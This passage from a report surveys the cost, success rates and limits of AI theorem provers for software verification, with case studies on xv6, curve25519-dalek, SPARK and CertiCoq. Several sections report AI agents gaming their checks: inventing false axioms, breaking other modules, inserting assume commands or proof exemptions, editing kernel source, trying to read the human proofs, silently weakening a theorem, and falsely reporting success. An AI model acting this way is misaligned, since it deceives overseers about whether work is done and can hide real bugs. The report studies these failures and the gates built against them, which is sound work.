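Let N be the number of proof obligations, c the average price of an attempt and p the share of attempts that succeed. If every attempt has the same chance, an obligation takes 1/p attempts on average, and the cost of proving a program is:

cost = N × c / p + rework

Rework is the same calculation for every obligation that changes when somebody edits the code or the specification.

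Dividing by p matters because published costs often leave out failed attempts. On NTP4VC-Pearl, Amazon's agent with Opus 4.8 cost an average of $32 for each obligation it proved. But Xu and colleagues had spent more than $1,500 by the time the agent had tried 31 obligations and proved 15, or over $100 per proof.

Even this is too optimistic, because some obligations are much harder than others. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-Flash, 36.7 percent of RAIN's attempts succeeded. Ten attempts at each theorem would have solved 99 percent of them if all had been equally hard, but solved only 55 percent because attempts kept failing on the same theorems.

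For example, suppose each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the obligations and 10 percent of the time on the other half. The easy ones take an average of 1.1 attempts and the hard ones 10, for an overall average of 5.6. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 50 percent gives only two attempts, which understates the cost. If the prover can never prove an obligation, more attempts won't help, and a person has to step in.

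### Pricing seL4 again

Xu and colleagues used a simple version of this calculation to estimate what AI would charge to prove seL4. They count about 70,000 goals in the proof, and about 140,000 distinct goals over the project's whole history, so rework has roughly doubled the total. Their price is $12.60 per problem, the average for a simple Lean prover called AxProverBase across several benchmarks:

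70,000 × $12.60 ≈ $0.9 million

140,000 × $12.60 ≈ $1.8 million

By comparison, the original proof took 20.5 person-years and cost about $2.8 million at the team's 2014 rates. On this estimate, AI would be cheaper but still expensive.

*Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower prices for LemmaNet, a prover for C programs. On obligations from SV-COMP, a software verification competition, LemmaNet cost an average of $0.48 per obligation, with $0.12 going to helper lemmas and $0.36 to the proof. It proved 298 of 641, so each successful proof cost $1.03 when failed attempts are included. NTP4VC, the larger benchmark to which Pearl belongs, also has obligations from real C projects such as the Linux kernel. On those, LemmaNet cost an average of $1.20 per obligation, with $0.17 going to helper lemmas and $1.03 to the proof. It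 proved 66 of 300, so each successful proof cost $5.45.

| Price taken from | Per obligation | 70,000 goals | 140,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxProverBase, several benchmarks | $12.60 | $880,000 | $1,760,000 |
| LemmaNet on NTP4VC, per proof | $5.45 | $382,000 | $764,000 |
| LemmaNet on SV-COMP, per proof | $1.03 | $72,000 | $145,000 |
| CoCo-Prover on NTP4VC, per proof | $0.41 | $29,000 | $57,000 |
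| RAIN with DeepSeek, per attempt | $0.014 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Nobody should believe that $1,000 would buy a proof of seL4. The answers differ so much mainly because the provers were working on different problems. The $12.60 average includes competition mathematics, where prices are much higher than for most software obligations. Xu and colleagues list several:

| Prover | Problems | Price per problem |
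|---|---|---|
| AxProverBase | Several benchmarks | $12.60 |
| Numina Lean Agent | Putnam competition, 2025 | About $50, up to $1,000 for the hardest |
| Aleph | PutnamBench, from past Putnam competitions | $68 |
| Archon | Research-level mathematics | $975 |

Yao and colleagues ran AxProverBase on small programs with GPT-5.6-Terra. It spent about $0.49 per problem on the 144 problems that both it and CoCo-Prover solved. At that price, 70,000 goals would cost about $34,000.

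Spending limits also affect the averages. LemmaNet stopped after ten minutes or 100 steps, so its failures cost little. At its price and success rate on NTP4VC, one pass over 70,000 goals would cost $84,000 and leave about 55,000 unproved. Dividing the price per goal by the success rate assumes that more attempts would eventually prove those too, which is doubtful.

The number of goals is also uncertain. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts about 20,000 theorems and lemmas in seL4, while *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100,000. One can always split a proof into more pieces, each of them easier. Three parts of Iris have 49 lemmas in Rocq and 72 smaller ones in Lean. Kan's agent averaged 149 seconds per lemma on the Rocq version and 97 on the Lean version, so the total was about two hours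 either way. Multiplying one project's goal count by another project's cost per goal can therefore give a badly wrong total.

More seriously, all these estimates omit the work people did to produce the list of goals. Many of seL4's 70,000 goals exist only because somebody had found the right invariants, which was most of the work, and broken the proof into lemmas. The estimates also leave out writing the specification and rewriting it when it turns out to be wrong.

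### What provers can prove now

Success rates from 2025 are already out of date. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust, including operating systems and storage software. o4-mini, a model from April 2025, proved 17 percent of them with a general coding agent. Opus 4.5, from that November, proved 94 percent, at an average of $13.65 per task.

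Scores on VeriSoftBench have risen just as quickly. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 500 Lean obligations from 23 software verification projects because the proofs depend on many definitions found nowhere else. The best general model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, proved only 41 percent, even when given exactly the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. According to Xu and colleagues, Aleph has since reached 94 percent.

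| Benchmark | What it contains | Best result | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 small Lean programs | 100% | CoCo-Prover |
| VERINA | 189 small Lean programs | 100% | CoCo-Prover |
| NTP4VC | 300 obligations from real programs, in Lean | 95% | CoCo-Prover |
| NTP4VC-Pearl | Obligations from small, difficult programs, in Isabelle | 89% | AoA |
| VeriSoftBench | 500 obligations from Lean projects | 94% | Aleph |
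| VeruSAGE-Bench | 849 tasks from Rust systems | 94% | Opus 4.5, 2025 |
| Vero | 43 multi-part tasks from code repositories | 60.5% | CoCo-Prover |

The perfect scores on CLEVER and VERINA are for proof alone, since Yao and colleagues gave the provers finished code and specifications. On NTP4VC, CoCo-Prover's 95 percent is not directly comparable with LemmaNet's 22 percent, because the two teams used different selections of obligations and different proof assistants. LemmaNet also used an older model, and CoCo-Prover could spend up to $30 on each problem.

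Vero is closer to real verification work because each task contains many obligations that share definitions and lemmas. General coding agents completed at most 3 of its 43 tasks. CoCo-Prover completed 26, which suggests that tracking the dependencies between obligations helps a great deal.

### What still fails

Long proofs remain harder. RAIN succeeded in 95.7 percent of attempts on theorems whose human proofs have at most 30 steps, but its overall rate implies only about half on longer ones. On seL4 itself, He and colleagues used small models, trained on existing proofs, to suggest one proof step at a time. They proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the rate was only about 20 percent for theorems with human proofs of more than ten lines.

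Xin and colleagues found that provers also did worse when a theorem rested on many layers of definitions. Gemini 3 Pro proved 48 percent of the obligations from ordinary-sized projects but only 18 percent of those from the two largest. Yang and colleagues saw a related problem in systems that hide some definitions and supply lemmas about them instead. Sonnet 4.5 kept trying to access the hidden definitions even when the lemmas were enough.

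Verification tools sometimes express a simple fact in a complicated form. One function in the Linux kernel reads through a string two characters at a time, so its position can never fall below where it started. But the tool that generates the proof obligation turns this into a long formula about memory addresses and number ranges. LemmaNet first has the model write and prove the simple version from the source code, then looks for lemmas that connect it to the formula. Zhao and colleagues examined 69 obligations that only LemmaNet proved and that needed helper lemmas. In 61, the lemmas made this kind of connection.

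The most important weakness is in finding inductive invariants. An invariant is inductive if it holds at the start and every step preserves it without help from other facts. Suppose a counter starts at 0, every step adds 2, and the task is to prove that it never reaches 7. The invariant "the counter is not 7" is not inductive, because a step from 5 would reach 7. The proof needs a stronger claim, that the counter is always even. This claim is inductive because 0 is even and adding 2 keeps the counter even, and it rules out 7 because 7 is odd.

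In a real system, the stronger claim may involve dozens of conditions that the original goal doesn't specify. Yang and colleagues blame this for Opus 4.5's failures on 17 percent of the tasks from Anvil's controller, which manages software running on many machines. Those tasks included the statements of the lemmas that human experts had used. Without these statements, Opus 4.5 proved only 41 percent of the tasks, at $96 per attempt, or about $234 per proof. Across all 460 tasks with such lemmas, removing them lowered its success rate only from 92 to 87 percent, but the average cost was $52, nearly four times the average for the full benchmark.

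Kan's perfect score on Iris fits with this. The agent used a newer model, but it also had the statement of every lemma, so people had already decided which intermediate facts to prove.

An obligation can also fail because it is false, like the one for the faulty midpoint line in binary search. More attempts then waste money, and you can't tell from the failure alone whether the code is wrong or the prover is weak. CoCo-Prover's reviewer therefore tries concrete values to find a counterexample. The prover can go back and try something else if the false goal came from a bad helper lemma or a wrong step, but if it came from the program, somebody has to change the code or the specification.

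## Whole systems proved with AI: hours, money and upkeep

A price per obligation leaves out the human work that a whole project also needs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes one such project in detail. The two MIT computer scientists used Claude Code to prove that xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, is correct. It took them 102 days, including building their own proof framework.

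### A small Unix in 102 days

The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, about three-quarters as many as seL4, but it includes a disk driver and a file system that survives power cuts, both of which seL4 leaves to ordinary programs. It also runs programs on eight processor cores at once. seL4's proof covers a single core and excludes devices that write to memory on their own. xv6's developers did not design it with proof in mind.

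Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the compiled kernel, which has 8,725 machine instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The theorem specifies what the console may show. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few permitted error messages. A faulty memory table or a damaged file could change that output, so the theorem rules out many kinds of bug. It also covers a few other commands, such as `cat` and `grep`, and files that have to survive a reboot.

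Eight cores can interleave their steps in far too many ways to examine one by one. The proof therefore uses concurrent separation logic, in which each piece of memory or device state has one owner at a time and a lock passes ownership from one core to another. Only the owner can change that state, so the proof can deal with one core running one function at a time.

This method also exposes bugs. In xv6, one routine sent user programs' output to the serial port and another sent the kernel's messages. Each checked that the port's buffer had room before writing to it, and the agents proved each routine correct by itself. But the two proofs could not be combined because both routines needed to own the same buffer. If both routines ran at the same time, the buffer could overflow.

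The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the `grep` program. One was an integer overflow, like the midpoint bug in binary search. The kernel never checked whether its count of links to a file had overflowed, so with enough links the count became negative, and deleting one crashed the system. The project also found a bug in the official RISC-V processor model that the proof relies on.

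Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, about 60 a day, with a median length of 13 words. Most just asked an agent to finish a proof. The longer ones told it which abstractions to use, and the project depended on them. For example, when the agents reached the file system, they specified every function in terms of raw disk blocks, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. The agents succeeded after the researchers made them define files and directories first.

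On several other tasks, an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. The researchers discarded the work and restarted with a more precise goal, and three parts of the proof took three attempts. In one case they had two more agents review the design. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished in two hours a proof that it had failed to complete in two days. Like the agents that Yang and colleagues tested, these agents were much better at proving lemmas than at choosing invariants.

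### Days, lines and tokens

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not log their hours. If both had worked on xv6 every day, including weekends, they would have spent 204 person-days, or a little under one person-year. Even then, they would have spent at most a quarter of an hour per line of kernel code, compared with half a day per line for seL4.

The proof itself is much longer than seL4's:

| What is counted | Lines | Lines per line of kernel code |
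|---|---|---|
| All xv6 files in Rocq | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| The part that agents wrote | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| The part that agents wrote about the kernel itself | 724,667 | 109 |
| seL4, proof that people wrote | 165,000 | 19 |

Tools generated the other 331,000 lines in the first row, mostly by translating the processor model and the compiled programs into Rocq. Even the lowest xv6 ratio is more than five times seL4's, partly because the xv6 proofs deal with machine code and eight cores. The agents also lengthened the proofs by often spelling out every small step instead of calling one of Rocq's search commands, which are short to write but slow to run. An agent later ported the whole development to Lean in about half as many lines, which halved the ratio without changing what was proved.

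When people wrote proofs, twice as many lines meant about twice as much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 20 person-years for seL4's 200,000 lines of proof and 3 person-years for the 42,000 lines for CompCert, a verified C compiler. That is 10,000 and 14,000 lines per person-year. The rate for xv6 is at least 1.3 million, so the length of a proof no longer indicates how much human work went into it.

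The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus an unreported amount for rented servers. But a subscription has a flat price, and the researchers used theirs very heavily. The agents sent the model 174.3 billion tokens, of which 171.8 billion were repeats that the AI company had recently processed, and the model wrote 235 million. Suppose new input costs $5 per million tokens, repeated input $0.50 and output $25. (The prices for new input and output match the $17.50 per problem that Amazon's Isabelle agent cost without a discount.) The bill would then be:

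171,800 × $0.50 + 2,500 × $5 + 235 × $25 ≈ $104,000

That is about 35 times the price of the subscriptions. Without the discount for repeated text, the total would be about $880,000, because the agents sent roughly 740 tokens for every one the model wrote. The estimate is rough because the researchers used an expensive model for planning and cheaper ones for routine proofs, but do not report how many tokens each used. They also lost the records of about 9 percent of the sessions.

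A little under a person-year of work would cost up to $129,000 at the seL4 team's 2014 labour rates. Adding the tokens at list price brings the total to about $233,000, a twelfth of the $2.8 million that the seL4 proof cost. Today's salaries would raise the total, but it would still be far below seL4's. For a company that wanted to repeat the project, $233,000 is a more realistic budget than $3,000.

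### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem limits what xv6 may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A kernel that did nothing would satisfy it, much like Leroy's compiler that returns an error message for every program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to run the system in an emulator to confirm that it responds. Unlike the seL4 team, they did not prove confidentiality, so one program might still learn another's secrets. The kernel may still halt when it runs out of certain resources, such as slots for inodes, the in-memory records of files in use.

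The proofs hold only for the model of the hardware. The RISC-V standard lets a chip reorder memory operations more freely than the model does, so the theorem doesn't cover every chip that follows the standard. The researchers used 77 short test programs to compare the model with an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model's disk always carried out requests in order and the emulator's disk did not. In an early version of the model, each core's writes also became visible to every other core immediately. The researchers corrected both errors, and each time the agents had to revise the proofs.

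Rocq checks the million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. But to know what the theorem means, somebody has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and 21,000 lines of processor model. Mistakes there are easy to miss. For a while, the theorem about surviving power cuts was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished.

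### A cryptographic library for $467

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) worked on curve25519-dalek, a widely used library that does elliptic-curve arithmetic for the messaging app Signal, among others. Their system, CryptoProver, runs a coding agent in a loop and checks the agent's work with Verus, a verifier for Rust.

People gave the agent the running code and a contract for each public function, stating what the function requires of its callers and guarantees in return. They also supplied a trusted library of definitions and arithmetic facts, including 48 axioms. The agent had to write the internal specifications and proofs that connect the library to the contracts. Using Claude Fable 5, it finished in 11.4 hours for $467. All 2,031 Verus checks passed, and the agent had not changed the running code.

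The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* presents a project that had already produced a human proof of the same library. Its developers reported that the work took three people five months of focused effort. Those 15 person-months are about 200 times the 11.4 hours, but that ratio is not a reliable measure of the speed-up.

Sun and colleagues say that the two figures are not directly comparable. Five months is calendar time, and nobody recorded how many hours the three people worked. The 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent supplying the contracts, the trusted library and CryptoProver itself. They also exclude the time people spent dividing the work into modules and choosing the order in which to prove them, which is a good part of an expert's work on such a project. The team expects a large saving in human effort but did not measure it.

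The older Claude Opus 4.8 completed the same task in 62.3 hours for $857. In a separate run, the team removed only the bodies of the proofs and left all the specifications in place, and Opus 4.8 proved 1,430 of 1,433 obligations for $748, or about 52 cents each. The three it failed to prove were among eight that the human proof had also left open. The encryption routine chacha20 was a much smaller job and had no earlier proof in this version. After people had written a formal version of the published standard, the agent completed the job in 15 minutes for $4.14.

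### Eleven invented axioms

CryptoProver's good result followed a bad one from an early version, which the team ran on curve25519-dalek with every specification in place and 1,178 proofs missing. After 52.2 hours and $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1 percent of the library's checks. The team then audited the result by hand.

Eleven of the proofs relied on axioms that the agent had made up, ten of which were false. Under one of them, any bytes are the correct compressed form of any point on the curve, which makes the compression function trivial to prove correct. In five more cases, the agent had finished a proof in one module by breaking the proofs in another, which went unnoticed because Verus had checked only the module the agent was working on.

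When the team started fresh sessions and stated the eleven properties properly, the same model proved all of them for $45. Every invented axiom the team traced came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own growing output.

The team had given the agent three rules: don't change the specification, don't add axioms and don't break other modules. A program enforced the rule about specifications, and the agent kept it through all 451 rounds of work. The other two rules appeared only in the prompt, and the agent broke both. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced instructions with mechanical checks, which they call gates, wherever they could. A round of work counts only if it passes all eight:

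| What an agent might do | What the gate checks |
|---|---|
| Report success without proving anything | The number of open obligations has fallen |
| Invent an axiom | No axiom has a name that was absent at the start |
| Weaken the specification | Its text is identical to the original |
| Break another module | Verus accepts every file the agent edited |
| Tamper with the checker or its settings | Those files are unchanged |
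| Copy the human proof from old versions of the files | The agent ran no command that reads them |
| Edit files that should stay fixed | Those files are unchanged |
| Use a command that skips a proof | There are no more such commands than before |

The gates depend on one another. The axiom gate compares only names, so an agent could keep an old axiom's name and change its content. In the main run, the team closed this gap by adding the axiom files to those that had to stay fixed. There may be other gaps, and the team does not claim to have blocked tricks it hasn't thought of. That is tolerable when the agent is only taking shortcuts. With a hostile generator, it would be safer to rely less on watching its commands and more on a final check, on a clean machine, that compares all the fixed files with the originals and runs Verus on everything else.

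The team also gave the same task to the same model in plain Claude Code, without CryptoProver's loop, search tools or gates. After 7.4 hours and $1,117, the agent said it was done, but seven errors remained. The team's sealed environment had blocked its 38 attempts to look through old versions of the files and five attempts to download something. CryptoProver did better for less than half the money. But the team ran each setup only once, and the comparison removed the loop, tools and gates together, so it doesn't show which of them saved the money.

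Agents also tried to avoid difficult proofs in the xv6 project. One could not prove that the kernel allocates files safely, so it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof easier. On another attempt, it added an axiom. The researchers noticed the source change because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy, and an automatic report listed the new axiom. The agent had been unable to prove the statement because it was false. The kernel had a bug that could make it lose track of a file's storage. If nobody had noticed the axiom, the bug would have stayed in a kernel with a proof of correctness.

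### Less supervision, weaker theorems

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that Philipp had AI agents write and verify at the German security company secunet. The software is written in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. It has about 78,000 lines, including encryption routines and programs for secure connections, and the verifier GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable work by hand.

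That range rests on one comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar version of FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. With agents, the work took about six hours of supervision, which gives the factor of 40. Including the time spent on reviews and on writing instructions for the agents lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". The other figures, 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros for the AI, cover FrodoKEM and two other modules, and Philipp says only that the remaining modules took comparable effort. The agents completed every module they attempted and failed only to prove that P ≠ NP, a long-standing open problem.

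The guarantee is weaker than the number of obligations suggests. GNATprove generates an obligation for each place where a program might, for example, read past the end of an array, and automatic solvers prove nearly all of them. For most modules, the agents proved only that such errors cannot occur, so the code will not crash in these ways but may compute the wrong answer. Only a few parts, such as the AES encryption routines and a human-written hash map, have proofs that they compute the right answer.

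GNATprove accepted two programs that contained bugs. The agent's version of FrodoKEM packed two bits into each number at every security level, which is correct only at the lowest. Official test data exposed the error. In the program for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys, and the program failed on its first encrypted message to an independent implementation.

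Philipp's agents also cheated. When one could not prove some obligations, it inserted commands that told GNATprove to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this in the instructions, the agent began to mark parts of the code as exempt from proof instead. Some code does need that exemption, so Philipp relies on written rules and human review to catch misuse. This looks risky given what happened to the prompt-only rules in the CryptoProver campaign. A gate that listed every exemption for a person to approve would take very little work.

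Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, aimed for a stronger theorem about a smaller piece of software. At one stage, the compiler CertiCoq can translate programs in either of two ways. Paraskevopoulou and a colleague had proved one correct by hand over several months. The other gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `y = g(x)` followed by `f(y)`. Paraskevopoulou had started a proof for it and given up.

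Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to finish the abandoned proof and got stuck. When told to start again with the earlier proof as a template, it succeeded in five days, with 114 prompts and 62.6 hours of active running. The new proof has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the template. Paraskevopoulou wrote none of it apart from correcting two commands near the end of one file, and did not record the hours spent checking on the agent between other tasks.

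This theorem is also weaker than the one people proved by hand, since it covers only programs that finish. The older proof also establishes that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation, by showing that the compiled program takes at least as many steps as the original. Naming intermediate results can reduce the number of steps, in one simple case from three to two, so this argument fails. When the agent ran into the problem, it removed the condition on the number of steps from the theorem and carried on without reporting it. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later proof needed the condition.

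### Keeping the proofs up to date

The xv6 theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. Any change to the source moves other code to new addresses, so even a trivial edit invalidates many proofs. Few people would be willing to repair them by hand every time.

The agents made 26 of these updates during the project, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure 25 of them. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the quickest took two minutes. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new source code added a check that changed the specification and moved most of the kernel's addresses. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8 percent of the agents' running time. If token use is proportional to time, an average update would cost about $75 at list prices.

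For comparison, a small optimisation in seL4 that took a day to write took two or three days to prove. But the comparison is imperfect, because most of the xv6 updates fixed bugs or tidied the code, while the seL4 changes that took the most work added features that broke basic invariants. xv6's closest equivalent is the switch to a memory model in which a write becomes visible to other cores only after a delay. An agent spent two days on that change without making progress, and the researchers do not give its total cost.

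They did find that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, because so many files depend on each one. Agents were also much better at writing new proofs than at revising old ones, where they tended to return to the old design. So AI has made upkeep very cheap when a change doesn't affect the invariants. Changes that do are still expensive, as they were for seL4, and the data don't show how much AI has reduced that cost.

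The hardware model also changed. Two updates to it took 0.8 and 1.7 hours of agent time. A third, which fixed the bug the project had found and included other changes, took 10.9 hours.

Checking the proof with a full build takes about 81 minutes for the Rocq version on a 24-core server, and the Lean version is about five times faster. Porting the proof from Rocq to Lean needed some supervision, though far less than the original proof. One researcher made the switch, and the other noticed little besides the speed, because both talked to the agents about the kernel and hardly ever about the proof language. In the past, moving a proof of this size to another proof assistant would have meant starting again.

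Proofs can also stop working when nobody has touched the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools and where Ochem is chief product officer. Ochem had proved some memory-copying routines seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but newer solvers search for proofs differently and could no longer find all of them. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off. With a few hints, an agent did it in about an hour, mostly spent running the solvers. It then simplified the proofs so that they passed with a time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600. This is a single success from a company with a product to sell, though the task suits an agent well because the code was correct and already contained most of the reasoning.

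AI may also be producing more proofs that are hard to maintain. Sun and colleagues compared an agent's proofs of curve25519-dalek with those written by people and found that the agent's were 16 percent shorter. But the agent's proofs handed hard arithmetic to the solver 409 times, compared with 92 times in the human proofs. People had broken such calculations into many small steps, so Verus can identify a step that fails. When a solver runs out of time on a large calculation, nobody can tell which part went wrong.

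The xv6 proofs have the opposite fault, with so many tiny steps that no person would want to maintain them. In both cases, the proof's owner will probably have to keep paying for agents as long as the software changes. Paraskevopoulou lists this dependence on commercial AI companies as a drawback of the method.

### Experts, favourable targets and few comparisons

The people who ran these projects were unusually well qualified. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and he and Zeldovich had already helped prove several file systems correct. Paraskevopoulou co-wrote the proof that served as the template. Rinard (2026), who had Claude Code write a compiler called Axon and Lean proofs that its output is correct, works at MIT and the National University of Singapore. These people could tell when an agent was repeating itself without making progress or had weakened a theorem. A typical software team has nobody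 who can recognize these problems, and none of the reports describes beginners attempting such a project.

The targets were also favourable. Sun and colleagues chose curve25519-dalek because it had a human proof to compare with, and chacha20 because it is small and has a published standard. CryptoProver's main result is on curve25519-dalek, the library they had used to develop and tune it. Only chacha20 tested the system on unfamiliar code, and that proof needed just 13 successful checks. Paraskevopoulou doubts that the compiler proof would have worked without a close template. The xv6 kernel was not designed for proof, but the researchers could alter it, and they removed a debugging feature that ignored the kernel's locks.

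Controlled comparisons are rare. CryptoProver's trial against plain Claude Code used the same model on the same task, but was run only once. No one has yet had people and AI prove the same system from the same starting point while recording everyone's hours. Published cases are also likely to be the successes, since a team whose agents made no progress has less reason to write a paper.

These weaknesses make a precise figure for the saving impossible, but they can't explain all of it. The seL4 team were experts too, and they had designed their kernel to be easy to prove. They needed 20.5 person-years, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed less than one for a kernel of similar size with far more concurrency. Better proof libraries and hardware models, which did not exist in 2009, explain some of the difference. Even if those had cut the work to a quarter, AI would still have reduced the remaining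 human time by a factor of about five.

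## The cost of saying what should be proved

The seL4 team spent about half a person-year on specifications and 11 person-years on the two proof steps, so specifications took 4 percent of the combined labour. If AI had cut the proof labour to a hundredth and left the specification labour unchanged, specifications would have taken 82 percent. In *FM-AGENT*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) describe the same shift across their field. Researchers gave little thought to the work of writing specifications while proofs seemed to take more work, and now specifications are one of the main obstacles to verifying large systems.

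No tool catches every wrong specification the way a checker rejects every bad proof. If a specification is wrong, the checker still accepts a valid proof that a program meets it.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the condition holds, and the proof takes a line or two. As in the earlier sorting example, the specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, with each element appearing the same number of times in both.

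Most tasks need more conditions than that. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give a Rocq specification for a small exercise, which is to sort the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on and leave the others where they are. It has three conditions. For the input [2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10], the only correct output is the same list again, but leaving out any one condition lets a wrong answer through:

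| Condition left out | Wrong output that then passes |
|---|---|
| The output is a permutation of the input | [0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0] |
| Elements at the other positions stay in place | [1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10] |
| Elements at positions 0, 3, 6 … are in ascending order | [10, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 2] |

A complete specification can still miss what the user wanted. Someone who has sorted a list of orders by date and then sorts it by customer probably expects each customer's orders to stay sorted by date. A program can shuffle each customer's orders and still return a permutation of the list that is sorted by customer.

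### Writing, reviewing, testing and vetting

Yang, Li and colleagues wrote specifications for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. This took researchers with years of theorem-proving experience several person-weeks, including reviewing one another's specifications. If "several" means five, each specification took about 73 minutes on average, which is often longer than a programmer would need to write the function itself.

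Larger programs need long specifications too. Donaldson counts about 4,000 lines to define the meaning of the languages that the CompCert compiler handles, and 6,000 for the compiler itself. The proportion is similar for seL4, which has 4,900 lines of specification for 8,700 lines of C. Cryspen, which makes cryptographic software, notes on its blog that some specifications end up as complex as the code. Donaldson also disagrees with an old claim by the computer scientist Anthony Hall that the mathematics of specifications is easy. In Donaldson's experience, a subtle flaw in a definition can make a theorem false and force people to redo much of the proof.

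Next, somebody has to read the specification and compare it with what people want. For the xv6 theorem, that meant reading 4,600 lines, and faster provers don't reduce that work. Even experts miss errors. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports on HACL\*, the cryptographic library from Project Everest, which has been in use for nine years. In that time, its developers have twice found errors in the specifications they were proving the code against, and each time they had to change both the code and the proofs.

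Testing a specification means checking that it accepts examples of correct output and rejects examples of wrong output. Yang, Li and colleagues had an average of 756 correct examples for each exercise. To get wrong ones, they put small faults into a correct program and kept ten cases in which its output changed. This takes little work when a trusted program already exists, but for a new kind of program, a person has to work out the right answers.

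The last job is vetting the trusted base. HACL\*'s proofs depend on the F\* tools, the compilers and the system libraries, and HACL\* also contains 1,800 lines of C that no proof covers. Bhargavan reports that users found bugs in those lines more often than anywhere else, for instance in code that handles byte order on machines the developers had not tested. CryptoProver's trusted library, which has 48 axioms, needs similar scrutiny.

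### Specifications written by AI

Yang, Li and colleagues had six language models, none newer than late 2025, write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval exercises. A specification passed if a prover could show that it accepted every correct example and could not show that it accepted any wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote passing specifications for 46 exercises, or 28 percent, and the worst did so for two.

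The 28 percent is a weaker measure of specification quality than it seems, because Gemini also had to write the proofs in this test. It could finish them for only 50 of the 164 specifications that people had written, even though most of those were presumably correct. A flawless set of AI specifications might therefore have scored about 30 percent. The clearest failures were the 36 specifications from Gemini that Rocq could not compile, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

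On other benchmarks, too, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from a bad specification or a weak prover. CLEVER requires a model to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden human-written one, and then write the program and prove it correct. Yang, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 0.621 percent, or one task in 161. CoCo-Prover's perfect score on CLEVER was for the proofs alone. VERINA tests specifications separately but judges them mainly against human-written ones, so people still have to write those first.

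*LiveFMBench* (2026) warns that AI's mistakes in specifications are often subtle, such as failing to state what a function must leave unchanged. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models had trouble writing specifications that compiled and gave the verifier enough information, though few of the specifications contradicted themselves. These errors take up time, but they at least stop the proof.

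A specification that lets an incorrect program pass verification is more dangerous. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 short C programs submitted to programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They asked several models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.5, to write a specification for each program. The models saw the contest problem and the program but weren't told whether the program was correct. If the specifications were faithful, the verifier should reject all 903 incorrect programs.

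Some wrong programs passed because their specifications were too weak to expose the bug, like the sorting specification that accepts an empty list. Others passed because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. Wang and colleagues tried having the model work out the intended behaviour from the problem description before seeing the code, then having a second model judge each draft. This did not fully fix the specifications. HoarePrompt, a rival method in which a language model reasons about the program in ordinary English without proving anything, was better at determining whether a program met its requirements.

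Ding and colleagues' system, FM-Agent, avoids some of the copying by working out what a function should do mainly from the functions that call it. For example, a C compiler that Claude Code wrote has a function that decides whether a word is a keyword. To save time, the function first rejects every word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters. The keyword `nullptr` starts with a different one, so the compiler fails to recognise it. When Claude Code wrote a specification from the function alone, it treated the 16-character rule as intended. FM-Agent derived its specification from the calling code, which needs every keyword recognised, and that specification exposed the bug.

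If a function has n callers, and caller i guarantees condition Pᵢ beforehand and needs Qᵢ afterwards, the combined specification is roughly:

before: P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

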